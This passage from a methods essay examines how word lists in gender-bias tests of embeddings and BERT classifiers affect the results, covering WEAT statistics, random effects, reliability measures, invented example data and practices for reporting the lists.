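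The test also treats every review as a separate piece of evidence, although thousands of them contain the same swap. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with an imaginary trial of two cat foods. A tester has seven cats, one for each day of the week. Every day for 28 days, the tester gives that day's cat one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening, and weighs what it eats. The 56 meals come from only seven cats, so they provide less evidence than 56 independent measurements would. In the film-review experiment, the four or five pronoun pairs are like the cats. Extra reviews make the average for those pairs more precise but provide no evidence about other pairs.

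The WEAT has a permutation test of its own. Its p-value is the share of ways to split the target words into two equal sets that give a larger difference than the real one:

$$p=\Pr_i\left[s(X_i,Y_i,A,B)>s(X,Y,A,B)\right]$$

Here *s* is the sum of the association scores in the first set minus the sum in the second. The words in two lists of eight can be split into two equal sets in 12,870 ways. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a toolkit for European languages, still includes this test to guard against large effect sizes that random splits could produce.

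The p-value reflects variation only among the target words. In the career test of Caliskan and colleagues, the targets are male and female names, so the p-value of about .001 reflects how much the names differ from one another. It doesn't support a conclusion about names in general, because the 16 names came from an earlier psychological study and were not a random draw from all names. In the mathematics and science tests, the gender words are the attributes. The test reshuffles the school subjects but keeps the gender words in place in all 12,870 splits, so those p-values don't show how the choice of gender words affects the result.

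Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), who invented the WEAT, explain in an early draft of their WEAT paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, that an embedding has no test subjects and offers no way to observe variation between people or trials. Their p-values come from using several words per category, and they warn that these mean something entirely different from the p-values of a psychological experiment.

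### Words are a sample too

Psychologists had met the same problem decades earlier. Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that the words in a language experiment have quirks, just as the participants do. An experimenter who allows only for differences between participants can mistake a quirk of the chosen words for a general fact about language. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the analysis treats the words as fixed when the conclusion is about words in general. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson later used simulations to show that, in extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

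The fallacy also affects the psychological tests on which the WEAT is based. Wolsiefer points out that if an analysis of implicit attitudes ignores variation between the stimuli, its results apply to new participants only if those participants see the same stimuli. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) finds that researchers seldom account for the sampling of stimuli, despite many warnings.

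Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, compared gender bias in embeddings trained on different Reddit communities. They measured bias as the average absolute cosine between neutral words and a gender direction. To see how much the word lists mattered, they redrew the gender words and the neutral words at random, with replacement, and recalculated the bias many times. The politics community had seemed more biased than the picture-sharing one, but the difference was probably not significant once they accounted for variation from the lists (p > .5). The programming community still scored as more biased than the politics one (p < .001).

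An article on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects that statistical work on stimuli tends to assume a random or representative set and pays little attention to how researchers choose them. It recommends choosing stimuli that have an effect for the reason the researcher has in mind. The objection applies to gender lists because researchers don't draw pairs such as *guy* and *gal* at random. If those pairs have a flaw, adding a hundred more with the same flaw would give a narrow interval around the wrong number.

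*Statistical inferences*, an online linguistics text, distinguishes broad inference, which reaches beyond the observed groups, from narrow inference, which concerns only those groups. Sometimes narrow inference is enough. Standard English has few enough gendered pronouns to list completely, so a tester who wants to know how a classifier reacts to *he* and *she* doesn't need to generalize to unseen pronouns, and the Wilcoxon test is adequate in that respect. But describing the result as the classifier's gender bias is a broad inference, because it also covers gendered words that weren't tested.

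### What averaging hides

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that the WEAT averages before it tests. It combines each gender word's cosines into one association score, and the later steps use only those scores. An average doesn't show how many measurements went into it or how widely they varied. Ten successes in 20 trials and two in four have the same mean, though the first is better evidence.

Averaging also affects the effect size. Suppose single cosines vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, and each half of the evaluative list has *m* words. An association score then has a standard deviation of

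$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use .08 for σ, roughly what they observed for neutral words. With eight words in each half, the scores have a standard deviation of .04. If male and female words differ by .02 on average, the effect size is about .5. With 25 words in each half, the same difference gives an effect size of about .8, because the standard deviation in the denominator is smaller.

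To show that the WEAT can find bias where none exists, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated two groups of eight gender words and drew all their cosines from one normal distribution. They picked an unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27. Simple t-tests on its individual cosines gave p-values of .02 for one half of the evaluative list and .22 for the other, much weaker evidence than the effect size suggests. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and reported that about 38 per cent of the samples had a WEAT score at least as extreme.

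The 38 per cent figure doesn't fit the simulation as described. Effect sizes from these simulated lists should have a standard deviation of about .5, which puts 1.27 about two and a half standard deviations from zero. Fewer than 1 per cent of samples should reach that value. The permutation test should also work properly here, because the simulated words are interchangeable. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that the WEAT often produces false positives.

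Cosines from real word lists are not independent, because a WEAT compares every gender word with the same evaluative words. A single odd evaluative word can therefore shift the scores of all the male words one way and all the female words the other. Neither reshuffling the gender words nor simulating each cosine independently can reveal this.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's alternative keeps all the individual measurements. Their hierarchical Bayesian model works with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. For each gender word, it estimates four average distances: to stereotypes of that gender, to stereotypes of the other gender, to control words about people, and to neutral control words. The model assumes that the averages for individual words vary around a shared one. For the distance *a* from word *w* to the stereotypes of its own gender, this means

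$$a_w\sim\mathrm{Normal}(\bar a,\sigma_a)$$

The model jointly estimates the shared average $\bar a$, the spread $\sigma_a$ and the values for individual words. It uses data from the other words to help estimate values for words with few measurements, and it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of one number.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's gender test used seven pairs, including *he* and *she*, *son* and *daughter*, and *uncle* and *aunt*, with 25 stereotyped occupations. In the Reddit embedding, the average distance from the gender words was around .6 for the occupations and .9 for the control words. But the distance was much the same whether or not an occupation's stereotype matched the word's gender. The Google News and GloVe embeddings also showed little difference. They conclude that the short lists in common use seldom give strong reason to claim a systematic bias,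 and recommend longer ones.

A wide interval shows only that the list is too short to tell whether there is bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak judge differences by whether two intervals overlap, which they call a crude approximation. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the quantities is clear. Their model also has no term for individual occupations, so it allows for quirks of individual words on the gender list but not on the evaluative list.

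### How well gender pairs agree

The reliability study by Du and colleagues is more favourable to gender lists. They trained 32 embeddings for each of six combinations of text and method, 192 in all, and applied three checks from the theory of psychological testing to them.

Test-retest reliability is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it under the same conditions, as in the 32 training runs. Du and colleagues measured it with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that stays the same from run to run. Most words and gender pairs scored above .6, a level they consider acceptable. Singular pairs such as *boy* and *girl* tended to be more reliable than plurals such as *boys* and *girls*, and rare words were more likely to have very unreliable scores.

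Internal consistency is the agreement between the parts of one measurement, such as the questions in a personality test or the pairs on a gender list. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* gender pairs, it is

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the tested words' scores with pair *i*, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their total scores over all the pairs. If the words that lean male with one pair also lean male with the others, the totals vary a lot and alpha is close to 1. If the scores from different pairs are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals is the sum of the separate variances and alpha is 0. For two pairs with variances of 1 and a correlation of .5, the totals have a variance of 3, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/3), or about .67.

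Du and colleagues treat .7 as acceptable, and their 23 gender pairs generally reached it. This seems to contradict the frequent disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found between single pairs, but alpha rises with the number of pairs. If all the pairs have equal variances and an average correlation of ρ with one another, then

$$\alpha=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only .09 is enough for an alpha of .7, and a correlation of .5 gives .96. So individual pairs can disagree often even when the average over all 23 is reliable.

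A researcher who ranks occupations by their association with gender, averaging over a couple of dozen ordinary pairs, can expect a similar ranking from another set of the same kind. Rozado's word-removal test also suggests this. Alpha is less informative about a classifier's total bias, because it depends on how scores rise and fall together and not on their level. If one pair gave every word a score .02 higher, alpha would stay the same. Two lists could therefore produce the same ranking but have averages on opposite sides of zero.

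The third check compared the cosine difference, RIPA and the neighbourhood measure, the three scoring rules that Zhang and colleagues used. The rules agreed poorly for most words and most gender pairs. Their different scales may explain some of this, since Du and colleagues also report correlations of .84 to .92 between the rules' scores for the tested words. The method that produced the embedding accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in agreement, far more than any property of the words.

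Du and colleagues studied only embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. They didn't examine validity, meaning whether the scores measure gender bias. They suggest extending reliability tests to finished applications.

### Testing a list on a classifier

A tester can check a list on a classifier with a few extra runs. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 200 short reviews each mention one character, as in "the ___ steals every scene", so that any of five noun pairs fits the gap. The tester scores every review with every pair, which gives 1,000 differences between male and female versions, and first averages them for each pair separately:

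| Pair (invented data) | Average male score minus female score | Average of the other four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *Man*, *woman* | +.004 | +.004 |
| *Boy*, *girl* | +.008 | +.003 |
| *Father*, *mother* | −.004 | +.006 |
| *Brother*, *sister* | .000 | +.005 |
| *Uncle*, *aunt* | +.012 | +.002 |

The overall average is +.004 in favour of the male versions. The middle column shows that the pairs give conflicting results, which a single score for the whole list would hide.

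The last column shows the average with one pair left out at a time. It stays positive whichever pair is left out, so no single pair is responsible for its direction. But it falls by half without *uncle* and *aunt*, so the tester should check whether something other than gender affects that pair's result, for example by comparing it with same-gender control swaps.

Resampling shows how much the average could vary with different pairs. The tester picks five pairs at random from the list, allowing repeats, averages their scores, and does this many times. The middle 95 per cent of the averages run from about −.001 to +.009. This interval is somewhat too narrow, because five scores tend to understate the spread among all the pairs the tester might have used.

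A statistical model can account for reviews and pairs together. Let $d_{rp}$ be the difference for review *r* and pair *p*:

$$d_{rp}=\mu+u_r+v_p+e_{rp}$$

The average bias is μ, the review's own tendency is $u_r$, the pair's is $v_p$, and $e_{rp}$ is whatever remains. If the last three have standard deviations of ω, τ and σ, then with *R* reviews and *P* pairs the standard error of the average is

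$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{P}+\frac{\omega^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2}{PR}}$$

If ω is .010 and σ is .020, the spread in the table implies a τ of about .006. A tester who leaves out the first term and treats the five pairs as fixed gets a standard error just under .001 and a 95 per cent interval from .002 to .006, so the bias looks highly significant. Including the first term raises the standard error to .003 and widens the interval to about −.004 to +.012, so the tester can't tell from these data which gender the classifier favours across pairs like these.

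Using a hundred times as many reviews would reduce the standard error only from .0029 to .0028, because τ²/*P* doesn't depend on the number of reviews. Using twenty pairs with the original 200 reviews would reduce it to .0016.

Standard software for mixed-effects models can fit this model, even when some reviews lack some pairs. Barr and colleagues warn against a common mistake, which is to let only the average score vary across reviews and pairs. If the tester enters raw scores instead of differences, the effect of gender must also be free to vary across both, or the model can produce far too many false positives.

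When a real review contains several gender words, changing one pair at a time leaves the others as they were, and a BERT-family classifier may react differently when all of them change together. The separate effects therefore may not add up to the score for the whole list, so the tester should also rescore the reviews with the whole list and then with each important pair left out in turn.

The other complication is that pairs differ greatly in frequency. In an ordinary swap test, a pair that occurs more often has more weight in the result. If the weights $w_p$ add up to 1, the uncertainty due to word choice is the same as for an equally weighted list of

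$$\frac{1}{\sum_p w_p^2}$$

pairs. By the counts in Jentzsch and Turan's appendix, their 341 pairs are equivalent to only about nine, assuming that every swap has the same influence. The full list is therefore far less of a safeguard against unusual pairs than its length suggests. A tester can give every pair equal weight instead, but the result then describes an average gender pair and not what happens when the gender changes in a typical review.

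Like Rozado's word-removal test, these checks can't reveal a quirk that all the words on the list share. To find one, the tester needs a second list, preferably of a different kind or by a different person. Suppose that five more invented pairs vary as much as the first five but average −.002. The two averages have opposite signs, but the difference of .006 is only one and a half times its standard error of .004, so ordinary variation between pairs could easily explain it. If a list of pronouns and a list of family words differed by much more than that, the tester would have evidence that the classifier treats the two kinds of word differently, and should report their scores separately.

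## How published studies choose and report their lists

Researchers need the exact word list from a bias test to repeat the test or try it with other words, but published papers often don't provide the list. The most detailed evidence comes from Antoniak and Mimno, who collected 178 word sets from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement. The sets represent gender, race, class, religion and other concepts, and the largest has 1,460 words.

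### Where the words come from

Antoniak and Mimno grouped the papers by the source of their words, wherever they could find one:

| Source of the words | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bias research | 7 | The lists of Bolukbasi and colleagues or Caliskan and colleagues |
| The texts under study | 7 | Frequent identity words in Wikipedia |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Words from the IAT |
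| The authors' own selection | 5 | Identity words that suit a set of tweets |
| Dictionaries and other lexical resources | 3 | Ready-made sentiment lexicons |
| Online workers | 2 | Ratings of how male or female an item seems |
| Population statistics | 2 | First names from official US records |

The counts for the 18 papers add up to 32 because many papers drew on several sources. Two of the counts may be slightly low. Antoniak and Mimno count two papers that used population statistics and three that used lexical resources, but in their discussion they name three and four. Some of the papers they name may not be among the 18.

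Every source of words has risks. Other researchers have already tried a re-used list on their own data, but its words may be rarer or mean something else in a new collection of texts. Online workers can supply up-to-date associations, but also their own prejudices. One lexicon checked by such workers lists *fat* and *wrinkled* under ugliness, so a group often described with these words would appear linked with ugliness in general.

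### Missing and contradictory lists

Antoniak and Mimno had trouble finding the word lists that published studies used. Some researchers had put their lists online without saying where, and others had written them directly into program code. Information about a single project was often scattered over several places, which in more than one case contradicted each other. Antoniak and Mimno never found the full list for one paper, and for several others they couldn't tell which list belonged to which experiment.

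Failing to report which list was used in each experiment can be as serious as omitting a list. The direction of BERT large's bias depended on the list used for film reviews, so even a reader who had all three lists couldn't interpret a score without knowing which one produced it.

Antoniak and Mimno's account is good evidence that influential studies have these problems, but it doesn't show how common the problems are. They don't name the papers or give exact numbers, and highly cited papers may not be typical.

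Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, later repeated the study. They reread all 18 papers and confirmed the counts of sources. They also rebuilt the embeddings and again found that different sets of female words gave different results. They don't report looking for the missing or contradictory lists, so the evidence for those problems still comes only from Antoniak and Mimno.

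The team also found problems with how Antoniak and Mimno had documented their own work. They had published their word sets, each with a category, a justification and a label, but not their code. Their paper left out some settings, which the team had to work out by trial and error or through long email correspondence. The reported cut-off for rare words was inconsistent, so the team tried three. The team also couldn't match the vocabulary sizes. From the same 28,472 Wikipedia articles, it got 228,318 different words, while Antoniak and Mimno had reported 546,828.

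Antoniak and Mimno reported that a single direction in the embedding captures less of the difference between two word sets when the sets are similar in meaning, and they found similar trends in all their collections of text. Van der Togt and colleagues found this trend in the Wikipedia and newspaper texts but not in the book reviews.

They also added pairings, which a swap test would need, to the published word sets. One set of female words contains *her* twice, presumably to pair it with both *his* and *him*, but a plain list of words doesn't show these pairings.

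### Recovering the film-review lists

Jentzsch and Turan remark that although many studies use such lists, "the selection of terms is not discussed much". They explain their own choices in some detail, but a reader can't fully rebuild their lists from the paper. The fifth pronoun pair and the contents of the WEAT-style list are uncertain, and the full list has gaps.

The appendix leaves out the rarest words, which hardly matter. A more important omission is that it gives the opposite-gender partner for only a few words. *Dude*, for example, occurs 2,089 times and could plausibly become *gal*, *chick* or *girl*. The appendix also doesn't mark which words Jentzsch and Turan changed in only one direction.

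The paper refers readers to the code for the complete list. The front page of *bias-bert* names the three options, *pro*, *weat* and *all*, but does not list the words or identify the file that contains them. It also uses *N* for what appears to be the training condition that the paper calls *R*, in which the words are absent from the reviews. Anyone repeating the experiment therefore has to search the code for the words and infer how the labels match.

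### Why the choice goes unexplained

Researchers rarely say why they leave out this information, but one of several probable causes is the habit of citing a well-known paper instead of defending their choice of words. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, surveyed 176 papers and found the same habit in how researchers define gender. One paper uses two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets", and another does so because its authors "follow the literature". If researchers always rely on an earlier paper, a choice can become standard without anyone having argued for it.

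Lists from psychology also gain some credibility from their source. But evidence that the words work in the Implicit Association Test (IAT), with human participants, doesn't show that they represent gender well in film reviews or tweets.

Page limits probably contribute too. Several hundred pairs are hard to fit in a conference paper, so authors move them to an appendix or a code repository. The list in the repository may then change after publication and no longer match the paper.

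There is also no generally accepted format for reporting a word list. The organizers of a 2020 workshop on gender bias in language processing required every paper to include a bias statement, which explains what harm the research concerns and who suffers it. A paper can meet such a requirement without documenting how it represents gender. For example, the bias statement in Jentzsch and Turan's paper, from a later workshop in the series, explains that a biased classifier could make some films less visible and that the lists cover only two genders, but it doesn't give the words.

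### The case for a shared list

Re-using a list has advantages. If two studies test different classifiers on the same texts with the same words, a difference in score can't come from the lists. A fixed list also keeps researchers from trying several and reporting only the one with the most striking result. The more people use a list, the more likely someone is to notice its faults.

Studies that reuse a list also reuse its faults. Devinney and colleagues found that several papers use the lists of Zhao and colleagues, which include *uterus*, *penis* and *testosterone* as words that have a gender by definition. Defining these words as gendered equates gender with anatomy, which excludes many trans people, and the words don't have partners that differ only in gender. The film-review appendix contains eight such terms. They occur only 244 times in total, too few to affect the scores noticeably,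 though they would affect a WEAT more.

A word can also have a different effect when a new study reuses it. In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) describe a study that borrowed *schoolgirl* from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had paired it with *schoolboy* and used the difference between the two words to help define a gender direction. As a general word for women, *schoolgirl* brings in pornographic associations that have little to do with most women.

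Bartl and Leavy re-used the expressions from the Equity Evaluation Corpus more carefully, leaving out *this girl* and *this boy* because people often call grown women girls but don't use *boy* in the same way for men. This change makes comparisons with earlier results less exact, but they explained why they made it. Reporting results for both the standard list and the corrected one keeps the comparison and shows how much the correction matters.

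### Whether reporting has improved

Devinney and colleagues read their papers in two groups, 126 that they collected in mid-2020 and 50 that they drew at random from papers published in 2020 and 2021. They recorded what each paper used to represent gender, and a paper could count more than once:

| What represents gender | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 27% | 36% |
| Unpaired word lists | 25% | 30% |
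| Word pairs | 21% | 18% |
| First names | 17% | 16% |
| Nothing, or not specified | 9% | 4% |

Word lists and pairs remained common, and the share of papers that didn't clearly define gender hardly changed, from 49 to 48 per cent. The share that considered only two genders fell more, from 94 to 82 per cent. But the two groups of papers are close together in time, and Devinney and colleagues didn't count how many papers published the words they used.

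Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues examined 90 bias tests from 77 papers on language models that generate text, covering race, religion and other groups as well as gender. For 20 per cent of the tests, the papers didn't list the words that stood for the groups, and for 71 per cent they didn't explain the choice of words. For example, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 describes part of its list as "male indicating words (e.g., man, male etc.)" without giving the remaining words.

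Most of these papers therefore gave their words, but fewer explained them. The figures leave out papers that applied an existing test unchanged, which could easily have cited a published list but may also have had less reason to discuss it. Antoniak and Mimno gave no comparable percentages, so the two surveys can't establish a trend.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, started with 137 candidate datasets and kept 16. It required full technical documentation and a replicable account of how each dataset was made, but it also excluded datasets for other reasons and doesn't report how many failed on documentation, so it can't show how common poor documentation is. The abstract mentions 24 benchmarks, which is inconsistent with the 16 datasets kept. The survey also illustrates the Equity Evaluation Corpus with a sentence in which a Black woman says that she loves a song,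 which the corpus's templates can't produce. Such errors are a good reason to check a list in the original paper rather than in a later description.

Some recent papers report their lists well, but these examples don't show how common good reporting is, partly because papers that print their words are easier to find. *How far can bias go?* (2024) prints its female and male words in an appendix and names the studies they came from. *Guilt by Association* (2026) prints five words for each gender and the formula that uses them, so readers can recalculate its scores. It uses the sign of each score to check whether each of 124 concepts leans female or male. Some scores are only .003 from zero, so another reasonable list might well reverse their signs.

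Printed lists also show choices that a short description would omit. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (2024) describes its nine words per gender as those of the WEAT's mathematics and science tests, but each of those tests had eight words per gender. The nine words combine the two lists and leave out *her*, *hers*, *him* and *his*, so "the WEAT words" can mean at least three different lists.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses 21 words for each gender, but the two lists do not fully match. The male list includes both *him* and *his*, while the female list has only *her*. The female list reaches 21 words by including *pregnant*, which has no male counterpart. Readers can see this mismatch only because the paper prints the lists. The paper also repeats its analysis with two other lists, one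 of first names and one of family words, other role nouns and pronouns.

Two other papers report how their results change with the number of gender pairs. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* reports lower bias scores with seven common pairs than with 94, and a couple of results were no longer significant. Effect sizes stayed the same or rose slightly. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) relates a word's position on a gender axis to how concrete people find the word. With gender words excluded from the comparison, the estimate is −.095 for an axis built from five pairs and −.187 for one built from ten. The direction is the same, but the size nearly doubles, which readers could not tell from either estimate alone.

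*MABPD* (2026), which studies political bias in news, also offers a useful model. It cites Antoniak and Mimno's warning and explains that its authors wrote the 451-entry lexicon themselves from definitions of 26 categories. It also tests how much the numerical score attached to each term matters. Removing the scores left 90.7 per cent of the selected evidence unchanged. This test does not cover the choice of words, which would require a second lexicon.

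*WinoQueer-NL* (Beuk and Spanakis, 2026), a Dutch test for bias against LGBTQ+ people, gives the fullest account of how a list was chosen. Beuk and Spanakis translated 177 stereotypes from an English test, had four native speakers check them, and dropped six, giving a reason for each. They then surveyed 43 LGBTQ+ Dutch speakers about which stereotypes were familiar in the Netherlands, and used the answers to remove another 26 and add 22, for a total of 167. They acknowledge that they checked the new stereotypes less thoroughly than the translated ones.

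They also specify which word replaces each identity word. For example, *transgender* becomes *cis* or *cisgender*, and *gay* becomes *straight* or *heterosexual*. A table shows how unevenly the identities occur, from 11,012 sentence pairs for *LGBTQ* to 1,674 for *non-binary*, so readers can take into account that an average over all the pairs gives *LGBTQ* more than six times the weight of *non-binary*. The nine identity words come from the English test, so even here most of the effort went into the stereotypes.

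### What to report

A report on a swap test should give every word and its replacement. A list of pairs isn't enough, because some words change in only one direction and *her* has two partners. A table with three columns can handle both problems:

| Word in the text | Male version | Female version |
|---|---|---|
| *her*, as in "her film" | *his* | *her* |
| *her*, as in "I liked her" | *him* | *her* |
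| *guy* | *guy* | *gal* |
| *lesbian* | *gay* | *lesbian* |
| *gay* | *gay* | *gay* |

The complete table should be in a plain file that people can read without searching the code. Antoniak and Mimno recommend giving each list its own label and using that label wherever the list's results appear. A version number would also help, since a shared list may change after someone finds a mistake.

A study should name the source of its word list and describe any changes, such as removing animal names. It should also explain why the list suits the texts and the kind of bias it measures. Writing that "previous work used this list" tells readers where the words came from, but not why they suit, say, film reviews. If the list leaves out first names or non-binary terms, the study should explain that too.

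Readers also need to know how often each word occurs in the test data, counted separately for each collection. Jentzsch and Turan's counts are unusually helpful but probably mix two collections. Studies should also report the coverage and the average number of swaps per text, because two lists of the same length can differ greatly on both.

Testers should repeat the main measurement with at least one other list, preferably of a different kind, and report the direction of the bias as well as its size. Results for individual word pairs can go in an appendix, along with any statistical checks on the list.

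Studies can report the most important information briefly. For BERT large, two sentences would have been enough: "With the pronoun list, 65 per cent of reviews changed and the total bias was −.0016, in favour of the female versions. With the full list, 83 per cent changed and the total bias was +.0009, in favour of the male versions."
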